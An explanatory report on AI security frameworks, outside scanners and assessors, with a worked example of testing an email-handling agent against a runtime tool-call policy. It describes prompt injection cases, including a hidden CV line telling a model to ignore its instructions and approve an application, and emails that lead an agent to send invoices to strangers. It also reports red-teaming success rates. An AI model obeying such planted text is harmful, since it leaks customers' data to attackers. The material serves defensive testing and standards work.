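# AI Security Frameworks and the Outside Scanners and Assessors Used to Check Systems Against Them

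## What frameworks, scanners and assessors do

An AI security framework is a published set of security requirements or risk categories for AI models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by calling software tools) and the programs around them. Each safeguard set out in a framework is called a control, such as a limit on which tools an agent may call. Both developers and outsiders can check a system against a framework. Some outsiders run scanners, which automatically test or inspect an AI system and report weaknesses. Others are assessors, people or firms that examine evidence and issue an opinion or a certificate.

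Suppose a company wants to buy an AI agent that reads customer email, looks up orders in a database and sends replies. The seller shows the company a B grade from a scanner and a certificate from an audit firm.

The grade is a letter calculated by a formula from the results of tests that someone ran on a particular target on a particular date. RiskRubric, a rating system of the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, works roughly like this. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) describes a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. If the target was the model inside the agent, the grade doesn't show what the agent would do with access to a mailbox.

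An audit firm that issues a certificate claims to have examined evidence and found that a specific product met a specific list of requirements. The Cloud Security Alliance says the evidence for AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, comes from a yearly review of controls and quarterly red-teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would.

The scanner's operator and the audit firm don't claim that nobody can hijack the agent. They don't know which mailbox and database permissions this buyer will give it, or which model the seller will be running in six months. The certificate is not a warranty either. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for such assessments, includes a note that a statement of conformity does not of itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee.

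### What there is to check

The email agent has several parts, and a check on one may not cover the others. One part is the model, the trained neural network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system, which a developer builds by adding an interface, data pipelines and safety filters to the model. One model can be used in many systems with very different risks, so the paper treats an outside evaluation of a model and a conformity assessment of a deployed system as separate jobs. An agent is a system that combines one or more models with tools, memory and a planning loop. Testing it means giving it whole tasks and watching what it does from start to finish.

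The agent probably reaches the order database through an MCP server, a program that gives AI models access to tools and data using an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool is a function that the model can run, such as "look up order" or "send message". The server also supplies a written description of each tool, and a dishonest author can write a misleading one. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore advises developers to distrust these descriptions unless they come from a trusted server. It also says that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles. A server's safety depends on how it was built, so someone has to inspect each server.

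An agent skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a task, such as processing a refund. In the Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder with one required text file. The agent loads only the skill's name and description at startup, reads the full instructions when a task seems to match, and opens other files or runs scripts as needed. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) warns that a malicious skill can direct its model to leak data, and advises reading all the bundled files of a less-trusted skill before installing it. Staged loading is one reason for that advice, because a harmful line can sit in a file that the agent opens only halfway through a job, and a scanner that reads just the main file would miss it.

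An assessor also has to check the organisation that runs the system, including who can change the agent's standing instructions and how quickly staff would notice a leak and cut off access. Sending prompts to the agent will not answer these questions, so the assessor has to read records and talk to people.

How much an outsider can find also depends on access. Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. Black-box access lets an assessor send queries and see outputs. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the internals, and white-box access extends to the model's weights, training data and development documents. A scanner that works through a public interface has only black-box access.

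### Why AI systems are harder to test than ordinary software

Prompt injection is text that an AI system reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. One candidate uses white text or something similar to hide a line telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. For the email agent, the equivalent is a stranger's message asking it to forward the last ten invoices.

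Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a database input field meant for data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. A language model can't enforce this separation because it takes in instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection and should instead limit the damage, mainly with fixed rules outside the model on what the agent can do.

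Tests that use a list of known attacks can miss new ones, since an attacker can always rephrase. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the effect on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. It used the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that the judge counts as successful. The judge is the part of a scanner that decides whether an attack worked. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then used one set of tasks to write new attacks for this model and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The same agent would have scored well on a scanner that used only the older attacks.

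Newer models are still vulnerable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers more than 250,000 attack attempts by over 400 people against 13 frontier models. Participants found at least one successful attack on every model, but some models were compromised far more often than others, so comparing models is useful even when none of them is safe.

Outputs also vary from one attempt to the next. A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely one. Outputs still vary at temperature zero, even though that setting should remove the randomness. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that a provider processes many customers' requests together and spreads them over different chips, both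 of which slightly shift the probabilities. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), AI agents ran the same tasks ten times. The spread between runs persisted at temperature zero and in some cases grew, and it was large enough that a gain of two or three percentage points in a single run could be noise.

Variation in a model's answers can change the result of a safety test. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model switched between refusing and complying with the same harmful request. The rate was 7.8% at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature one. The paper estimates that testing each prompt once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and it recommends at least three tries per prompt.

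Attackers can try more than three times. When CAISI repeated each of five attack tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have raised the rate to practically 100%. The lower figure suggests that attacks nearly always failed in some scenarios and quickly succeeded in others, a difference that can't be seen in an average over single attempts.

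Scanners that use a language model add their own randomness. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, describes two customers who scanned unchanged code twice and got different numbers of findings. If the scanner's model makes *L* random decisions during a run, and each has a probability of at most *p* of coming out the same way twice, then two runs match throughout with probability at most *p*^*L*. With *p* = 0.99 and 200 decisions, that limit is about 13%. Moving decisions from the model to ordinary code lowers *L*, which helps much more than turning down the temperature. A buyer who sees nine findings in March and twelve in April can't conclude from the count alone that the product got worse.

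Sometimes, though, the product really has changed, because providers retrain models, edit standing instructions, adjust safety filters and reroute requests, often under the same product name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven publish numerical safety results, but none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now answering requests is the one in the safety documents. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several model versions since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall worked from public documents and ordinary access, so an assessor with a contract might learn more.

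To measure how often such changes happen, Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers serve a model) every hour for over four months and compared the probabilities returned for a single token. They flagged 36 likely changes at six of the ten providers. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it works only on endpoints that return probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large gateway did so. Where the method works, price shouldn't prevent monitoring, since it costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint.

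### Who checks, and what they issue

The seller in the example could have run the scan itself. ISO/IEC classifies assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the supplier checks its own product. A second-party assessment comes from someone with an interest in using the product, such as the company in the example if it tries to hijack the agent before signing. A third-party assessor is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. A consultant whom the seller hires and directs to audit its product is still doing first-party work, because the seller controls the assessment. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, adds government as a separate fourth category, while ISO/IEC gives consumer-protection regulators as an example of the second party.

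A company assessing its own system has the best access to it, but also the most obvious motive to find nothing. A customer knows its own set-up, which no outsider does, but it usually sees only the system's outputs, and the provider's terms may limit what it can test. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies' terms restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage outside testing. Third parties are independent and have skills that the other two often lack, but they are scarce. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper from the UK's technology ministry, reports that the country's AI assurance market has over 524 companies, of which third-party firms make up a relatively small portion.

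A third-party check usually has a scheme owner, the body that writes a framework's rules and decides who may test or certify against it. The scheme owner can be a government agency or a trade association. It can also be an assessor, which then works under its own rules.

In ISO/IEC's terms, a scan is testing, which means determining characteristics of an object according to a procedure. It produces findings and perhaps a grade, but not a decision that the product meets a requirement or a signed statement saying so.

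ISO/IEC defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision that follows a review of the evidence, that a product has been shown to fulfil specified requirements. Under this definition, an attestation by the supplier is a declaration, and one by a third party is a certification. American accountants use the word more narrowly, for an engagement in which a licensed accountant examines evidence and gives an opinion. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki of the accountants' professional body insists that SOC 2, a widely used report on how service companies protect customer data, is an attestation of this sort and "not a certification". She also objects to badges that imply every such engagement examined the same things. A buyer has to read the report to learn what the accountant examined.

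Accreditation is a formal check, by a higher body, that an assessor is competent and impartial. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, says in *Accreditation vs Certification* that its job is to "check the checkers". Accreditation covers only specific activities. UKAS gives the example of a laboratory that is accredited to detect COVID-19 antigens in saliva swabs, but not for other samples or other antigens. By the same logic, an audit firm's accreditation for certifying quality management is little evidence that it can test an email agent. It also matters who granted the accreditation. ISO/IEC allows an accreditation body to draw its authority from government, contracts, market acceptance or scheme owners, and a scheme owner that wants its certificate to spread has a reason to approve assessors generously.

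Because products change, the checks behind a certificate must be repeated to keep it valid, which ISO/IEC calls surveillance. If the product stops meeting the requirements, the issuer can suspend or withdraw the certificate. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by the certified vendor Fin, gives a validity period of 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months. An unannounced update could therefore go untested for up to three months.

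### Measuring a scanner

Four numbers describe the mistakes scanners make. In a hypothetical case, a scanner inspects 100 agent skills, and careful human reviewers then determine which are malicious.

| | Malicious | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner flags it | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Scanner passes it | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose a scanner checks 100 items, 20 of which are problematic, and flags 16 of those 20 along with 8 of the 80 acceptable items. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of problematic items that the scanner flags, which is 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of acceptable items that it leaves unflagged, which is 72 of 80, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are problematic, which is 16 of 24, or 67%.

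Precision depends heavily on how common the problem is. If the same scanner checks a marketplace of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, it catches 80 of the malicious skills and also flags 990 of the 9,900 acceptable ones. Its precision drops to about 7%, although its detection and false-alarm rates haven't changed. A vendor that tests its scanner on a sample half full of malware can therefore report a much higher precision than customers will get in a marketplace where malware is rare.

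Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would give. The scanner and the reviewers agree on 16 + 72 = 88 of the 100 skills. But the scanner passes 76% and the reviewers accept 80%, so they would often agree even if the scanner chose at random. The expected chance agreement is 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.656. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most there could have been:

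κ = (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) ≈ 0.65

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If reviewers pass 80 out of 100 skills, a scanner that passes everything would agree with them on 80 but have a kappa of 0. The same calculation can compare two scanners without reviewers, but a high kappa then shows only that the scanners agree, and both may be missing the same attacks.

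These errors also affect attack success rates, because a judge is a rater too. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 attacks on the email agent work, and that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity as the scanner above. It counts 80 of the real successes and 90 of the failures as successes, so the buyer sees an attack success rate of 17% instead of the true 10%.

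## Writing a security framework that can be tested

A scanner's sensitivity or an attack success rate can be interpreted only after someone decides what counts as a weakness, and framework writers make that decision. They collect threats, group them, write a control objective for each group, turn each objective into requirements that a system can pass or fail, and attach a test and a list of evidence to keep. They then map the requirements to other frameworks, consult, publish and number the version. Most published frameworks stop partway through this sequence, so whoever assesses a system has to supply the missing steps.

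### Collecting and grouping threats

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes two threat lists for AI. OWASP (2026) released the newest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications (programs built on large language models) on 3 August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. A companion list covers agents, and CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates its first edition to 9 December 2025.

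OWASP ranked the risks in its 2026 LLM list using practitioners' votes, which counted for roughly 75% of the ranking, and records of real incidents, which counted for 25%. Cyber Security News reports that the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and collections of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

The weighting mattered because prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", which it calls a "defense effect", according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. This is plausible, but the incident count can't confirm it, since a rare threat would produce the same low count. CAISI's red-teaming competition, in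 which attackers compromised all 13 models, is better evidence that the attacks work. The 75% weighting is still a choice, like the weights in a RiskRubric score, and a different choice might have put another risk at the top.

The way a list groups risks also affects how many incidents are counted under each entry. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* describes an attacker who tricks an invoice-processing agent into emailing sensitive documents to an outsider. This is an example of ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, on the agent list. On the LLM list, it could be prompt injection (the cause), excessive agency (the permission that made it possible) or sensitive information disclosure (the result). A database that records mainly results would therefore undercount prompt injection, regardless of what defenders do.

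Groups of risks are most useful for writing tests when the risks in them share a remedy. For example, Infosecurity Magazine names the main causes of excessive agency as excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy, and OWASP advises developers to give agents fewer tools, with narrower functions and permissions. An assessor can check all of this without knowing which attack to expect.

MITRE ATLAS classifies threats by attackers' tactics (what they are trying to achieve) and techniques (how). MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains the catalogue. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 16 tactics and 84 techniques in version 5.1.0 of November 2025, up from 66 techniques a month earlier, and dates version 5.4.0 to February 2026. Version 5.4.0 added the technique "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool", according to an online profile titled *MITRE Corporation*. ATLAS also grades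 the evidence for each technique. In MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The grades help a drafter decide whether to make every company pay for a defence against something that has happened only in a laboratory.

MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, is an example of how to turn incidents into priorities (MITRE, 2026). MITRE matched the attack patterns to ATLAS techniques, mapped the order in which attackers used them, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. A control at a chokepoint can stop several attacks, so it is a good candidate for a requirement. MITRE is also writing runnable attacks. Early scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and MITRE plans plugins for Caldera, its attack-simulation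 software (MITRE, 2026).

### Where the main frameworks stop

Risk-management guidance describes how to think about threats and leaves most decisions to the organisation using it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is the best example. Version 1.0, from January 2023, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under entry Measure 2.7, an organisation evaluates and documents the security and resilience of its AI system. A seller that tested its email agent, found that strangers could hijack it and recorded the result would have done what the entry describes. The entry is reasonable as guidance on managing risk, but an assessor could not use it to fail a product.

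On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. US agencies now use "SI", short for "super intelligence", in place of "AI" under an executive order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September. The change of name doesn't restrict the framework to superhuman systems.

Two newer NIST projects focus on security, and both are unfinished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework consists of outcomes, such as access permissions that are set in a policy, managed, enforced and reviewed (PR.AA-05). The profile adds considerations specific to AI. It covers uses including power grids and customer service, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft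 of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft, which NIST planned to follow with an initial public draft in 2026.

The other project is a set of control overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls and guidance made by tailoring a baseline, in this case SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Its control AC-6, least privilege, limits users and programs to the access their tasks need, and an overlay for agents could specify how that limit applies to a mailbox. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed use cases, two of them for agents. As of 20 October 2026, though, NIST had produced only a concept paper and, in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*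 (2026), an annotated outline for predictive AI, so nobody can yet test an agent against a finished NIST overlay.

Management-system standards set requirements for the organisation. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers areas such as policy, responsibilities, risk assessment and internal audit. One control in its annex has the organisation decide at which stages of an AI system's life to keep event logs, at a minimum while the system is in use. A certification auditor can verify that the organisation made this decision and followed it, but this does not establish whether the logs would reveal a hijacked agent.

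A control catalogue gets closer to the product. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) released version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix (AICM) in June 2026. It has 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). The often-quoted figure of 243 comes from CSA's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025). The package also includes auditing guidelines and a 320-question questionnaire, which companies use in STAR for AI, CSA's programme of self-assessments and audits. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) considers this packaging more important than the extra controls, and the controls' wording supports that view. Control AIS-11 reads, in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents," which would give an assessor little to check against without the auditing guidelines.

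Baseline technical standards set minimum requirements for a system and the people who build and run it. Cyber Compliance Watch lists the main European one as ETSI EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it around the end of 2025 and based it on a UK government code of practice. One provision limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs to function, and requires a risk assessment of those permissions. An assessor can apply this provision by listing each permission and asking what it is for, although assessors may still disagree about what the system needs.

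OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is the most explicit attempt to write requirements that a system can fail. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. The preface to a draft (*序文*, on a Japanese translation site) excludes "subjective or aspirational guidance" and has every requirement begin with "Verify that". A separate wiki lists suggested audit steps, tools and evidence for each requirement.

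The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open-source tools for AI defence, introduced its SAFE guidelines at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, along with open agent-security tools. *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* (Kerravala, 2026) presents the guidelines as a framework for safer deployment in companies. Open tools let a buyer and a seller run the same check and compare the results, but a company still has to decide what to require.

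### From a principle to a pass or fail

Most people would agree that an agent must not exceed its authority. Testing this takes several further decisions, which the email agent can illustrate.

The buyer and seller first need to write down what the agent's authority is. Login details won't do, because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. Suppose they agree on this policy:

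- The agent may read messages in the support mailbox.
- It may look up an order only if the order belongs to the customer who wrote.
- It may reply only to the address the message came from, and may attach only that customer's own invoices.
- It may issue a refund only after a named employee approves the amount and the recipient.

The requirement is that, before every tool call, the runtime (the ordinary software that carries out the agent's actions) checks the tool and its parameters against the policy and blocks any call that breaks it. The language model plays no part in the decision. This wording combines two requirements from *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, an AISVS draft from April 2026. Beard, a consultant at the assessment firm LRQA, writes in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that the final version of the chapter also covers runtime authorisation and human approval.

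The assessor starts the test by bypassing the model and sending 200 calls straight to the runtime. Half of the calls break the policy, for example by looking up a stranger's order, and these cover every tool and every rule. The other half are legitimate, because otherwise a runtime that blocked everything would pass.

Next, the assessor tests the whole agent by planting a different attack in each of 50 customer emails and running each one six times, for 300 attempts. An attempt succeeds if the mail server or the database records an action outside the policy. This test can reveal actions that bypass the runtime's check, which direct calls to the runtime would miss.

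The pass threshold for the 200 direct calls can be 100%. The runtime is ordinary code and should give the same answer every time, so any wrong decision is a bug that the seller can fix.

If the framework allows no successes in the 300 attempts on the whole agent, an agent against which attacks truly succeed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of withstanding 300 independent attempts, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. A clean result would let the assessor say with 95% confidence that the true rate on attacks like these is below about 1%. But the 300 attempts are 50 attacks, each run six times, and CAISI's repeated trials suggested that runs of the same attack aren't independent. In the worst case the repeats add no information, so the assessor has only 50 independent attempts, and a clean result excludes only rates above about 6%.

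Suppose instead that the framework allows a rate of 1%, or three successes in 300. Even if the attempts were independent, an agent whose true rate was 2% would pass about 15% of the time. A stricter rule would catch more of these agents but also fail more that are good enough. More attempts would reduce both errors but raise the cost of testing.

Someone has to decide whether 1% is tolerable, because statistics can't determine that. If the agent receives 1,000 hostile messages a month, 1% means about ten breaches. That might be acceptable if a breach reveals a delivery date, but not if it sends a customer's invoices to a stranger. Someone also has to decide what to count. If the model tries to send the invoices and the runtime stops it, the requirement above treats that as a pass. A more cautious framework could count the attempt as a warning, since it shows the model would have obeyed the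 attacker and only one safeguard was left.

**The log.** The draft AISVS chapter requires audit records with enough context to reconstruct who acted, for which user, under what authority and with what outcome. For one of the 300 attempts, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test reference | Attack 31, run 4 |
| Agent and version | Support agent, build 118 |
| Acting for | Sender of message 20417 |
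| Proposed action | Send email to an outside address, with ten invoices attached |
| Policy version | 3.2 |
| Decision | Blocked: recipient is not the sender |
| Human approval | None requested |
| Outcome | Nothing sent |

The assessor should compare these records with the mail server's own log. A message that appears on the server but not in the agent's log was sent by a route the runtime doesn't control. The versions matter because a pass for build 118 under policy 3.2 is weak evidence about later versions of either.

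### How honest assessors reach different verdicts

Suppose two assessors check a weaker version of the email agent against AIS-11, the one-sentence AICM control on boundaries for agents. The seller has an approved document listing the tools the agent may use, and has included an instruction in the model's prompt to answer only the customer. But the mail tool can send to any address.

The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for companies that build AI applications give auditors six steps for this control. Among other things, the auditors check that the company has documented the agent's permitted actions, enforced the limits by technical means such as isolation or filters, and hardened its prompts against misuse. The guidelines don't specify how many of the steps a company must satisfy, so two careful and honest assessors can reach different results. One finds the document and the hardened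 prompt, writes up the open mail tool as an improvement to make, and passes the agent. The other considers technical enforcement essential and fails the agent.

Under the requirement from the worked example, both would fail the agent, because the runtime doesn't block a message to an outside address. Specifying which component must do the blocking and what it must block removes most of the disagreement, but not all of it. The draft AISVS chapter calls for "fine-grained policies", and assessors could differ on whether "may email any existing customer" is fine-grained enough.

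The same control can also mean different things for different companies. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), auditors checking AIS-11 examine whether the model supports agent-like behaviour, its internal guardrails such as refusals, and the documentation of its limits. A model provider could satisfy all of this, and the email agent built on its model could still write to anyone. The guidelines also tell auditors to apply professional judgement and adapt their procedures, which is sensible in a fast-moving field but makes verdicts more likely to differ.

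Some requirements cause problems because no system can meet them as written. AICM control AIS-15 calls for mechanisms that enable a model "to clearly distinguish" a user's instructions from data and system instructions. No language model can do this reliably, for the reason David C gave. An assessor who read the control literally would have to fail every product, while a lenient one would accept any mechanism that helps a little. "Limit what a deceived model can do" is a better requirement, because developers can meet it.

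Drafters can also let the company being assessed set the threshold. AISVS requirement C9.4.3 reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A company that rotates these credentials once every ten years would meet the requirement. OWASP may have good reason to omit a number, since no single interval suits both a hobby project and a bank. A framework could instead set a default, such as 90 days, and let companies use a different interval if they give a written justification that the assessor reads.

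### Process or outcome, detail or durability

A requirement can concern what a company does or how its system performs. Under CSA's guidelines on validating a model's output, for example, auditors confirm that the company runs regular red-team exercises and acts on the findings. Process requirements like this one suit different products, need no numerical threshold, and stay valid when attacks change. But a company can hold an exercise every quarter, fix a few findings each time, and still have an agent that is easy to hijack.

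Measured outcomes are closer to what a buyer wants to know, but they depend on the attacks used, as CAISI found when its red-teamers wrote new ones. Developers can tune their systems to attacks that the framework prescribes, but if assessors choose the attacks, results from two firms aren't comparable. One compromise is to publish some of the attacks, have assessors write new ones for the rest, and report the two results separately.

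The worked example suggests a third option: requiring a particular safeguard in the design. An assessor can test exactly whether the runtime checks every call, because that is a fact about the software. Where such a safeguard exists, the framework should probably make it the firmest requirement and use success rates as supporting evidence. The safeguard won't help with failures within the agent's authority, such as making a false promise in a reply to the right customer.

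Detailed requirements make tests repeatable but go out of date quickly. ATLAS gained 18 techniques within about a month in late 2025, so a framework with a test for each technique would have been outdated almost immediately. ISO/IEC 42001 avoids this problem by including little about particular technologies. AISVS is more exposed to it because it has a whole chapter on the Model Context Protocol, which would lose most of its value if developers moved to another protocol. Drafters can get some of the benefits of both approaches by keeping requirements general and putting details that will date elsewhere, as OWASP does with its wiki and NIST plans to do with overlays on SP 800-53. They can also word requirements to last, as the draft AISVS chapter does by requiring "current recommended protocols" for encryption and giving TLS 1.3 or later only as an example.

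ETSI set a single baseline, which is easy to understand and hard to misrepresent, since a product either meets it or doesn't. But a baseline low enough for a small company to meet may be too low for a hospital. AISVS has three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, Level 2 for those that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 for critical infrastructure and other high-value targets. OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least Level 2, but organisations choose their own level.

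In the April draft, Level 1 requires human approval before an agent takes an irreversible action, but only Level 2 and above require the approval to show the complete action and apply to exactly that action. At a company that meets only Level 1, an agent could therefore pay a different refund from the one an employee approved. A seller that advertises "AISVS verified" without giving the level leaves out information the buyer needs.

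### Mapping between frameworks

A company that sells to banks, hospitals and governments may have to meet several frameworks at once. Mappings show which requirements overlap, so the company can reuse evidence from one framework for another. OWASP's (2026) announcement of its new LLM list included a mapping to established security, risk and compliance frameworks. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a wider effort called MOSAIC, in which several standards groups link their terms and controls through a shared taxonomy.

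CSA's mapping is useful because it includes counts. For each of AICM's 247 controls, CSA judged whether another framework covers it fully (no gap), partly, or not at all (full gap).

| Framework compared with AICM | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | CSA's rating of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 (German criteria for AI cloud services) | 210 | 34 | 3 | Highest |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 | High |
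| AIUC-1 | 70 | 73 | 104 | High |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | Moderate |
| NIST AI RMF and AI 600-1 | 18 | 119 | 110 | Lower |

The mapping starts from AICM's controls and shows that ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 59% of them. That figure doesn't measure how much of ISO/IEC 42001 a company meets by following AICM. Measuring that would require starting from the ISO requirements and looking for AICM controls that cover them.

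The ratings also involve more judgement than the counts. AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents, gets "High" although it fully covers only 28% of the controls. Bregkou explains that 97 of its 104 full gaps concern matters like physical security and human resources, which AIUC-1 leaves to other standards by design. Without those 97, AIUC-1 fully covers 70 of 150 controls, or 47%, which is still below ISO/IEC 42001's 59%. Bregkou says the NIST gaps are also by design, yet the NIST documents get "Lower". A buyer will learn more from the rows that matter for the product than from the rating.

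Partial gaps need the most care. AIS-11 and the runtime requirement from the worked example both concern limits on agents, so a mapping would probably link them. But the weaker email agent passed AIS-11 with one assessor and would fail the runtime requirement with any assessor. If a company relied on that link to reuse its AIS-11 evidence for the runtime requirement, it would be making a claim that nobody had tested.

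### Drafting groups, consultation and versions

People from public agencies, research organisations, security companies and volunteer communities write these texts. NIST's Cyber AI Profile names nine authors, two from NIST and seven from MITRE. More than 6,500 people contributed through NIST's "community of interest", according to ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework* (2025). NIST held workshops and meetings before it published the preliminary draft, then gave the public 45 days to comment.

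Some of the people and organisations that write AI security frameworks also sell tests or protection against the threats they describe. OWASP credits hundreds of experts for the 2026 LLM list, whose founder, Steve Wilson, is chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam. The security company Palo Alto Networks contributed to the list, and F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo became sponsors of the wider project in 2026. Jim Manico founded AISVS and leads it with Otto Sulin, Rico Komenda and Russ Memisyazici. CSA's Security Controls Catalog Working Group developed AICM with others in its research community. MITRE wrote some of the agent techniques in ATLAS with Zenity, which sells security for agents. ISO/IEC 42001 comes from a joint committee of ISO and IEC whose members are national standards bodies, and ETSI's standard comes from a technical committee of its member organisations.

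Requirements can change considerably during consultation and editing. In the April draft of AISVS, item 9.4.4 called for agent credentials to change on a schedule and at signs of compromise, with rapid revocation. In version 1.0, the item is numbered C9.4.3 and contains only the schedule. Short requirements are easier to pass or fail, since an assessor doesn't have to decide what to do with a company that meets half of one. But anyone who wrote a test from the draft now has the wrong requirement number and text.

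OWASP's rules for AISVS deal with this by locking each stable release in its own folder and putting all later work in a new one. They recommend citing the version with every requirement, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3", because a bare number refers to the latest text. Citing the version also makes sense for the other frameworks, since a contract signed in early 2026 that requires only "the AI Controls Matrix" could mean either 243 or 247 controls.

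## RiskRubric and rating by several outside scanners

Most of the frameworks described so far let the assessor choose the tests. RiskRubric, the CSA rating system that produces grades like the B in the email-agent example, includes its own tests, which outside companies run. As the scheme owner, CSA sets the method.

Version 1 of RiskRubric, from 2025, rated only models and used one scanner. CSA announced version 2 in June 2026. It plans to rate MCP servers and agents as well, and to combine scores from several scanners.

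### Version 1: one scanner for every model

*Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) listed more than 40 models at the launch in August 2025. The scanner sent each model over 1,000 reliability prompts and over 200 adversarial prompts. By the general release on 18 September, RiskRubric covered hundreds of models, according to *RiskRubric.ai Now Generally Available as the First-Ever AI Model Risk Leaderboard* (PR Newswire, 2025). CSA led the project with Noma Security, whose tools automated the tests. Two other AI security companies, Haize Labs and Harmonic Security, contributed.

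Each model received a score from 0 to 100 on each of six pillars, which a formula combined into a total and a letter grade:

- **Transparency:** what the developer has published about its data, training and licence terms.
- **Reliability:** how much the model's answers vary when the scanner repeats a prompt.
- **Security:** how well the model resists prompt injections, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) and attempts to make it run hostile code.
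- **Privacy:** whether the model asks for personal data or leaks its training data.
- **Safety:** whether filters for harmful content hold up against adversarial prompts.
- **Reputation:** the model's history and its improvement over time.

Transparency and reputation depend on documents and records, so a fifth of the version 1 total didn't come from prompting the model at all.

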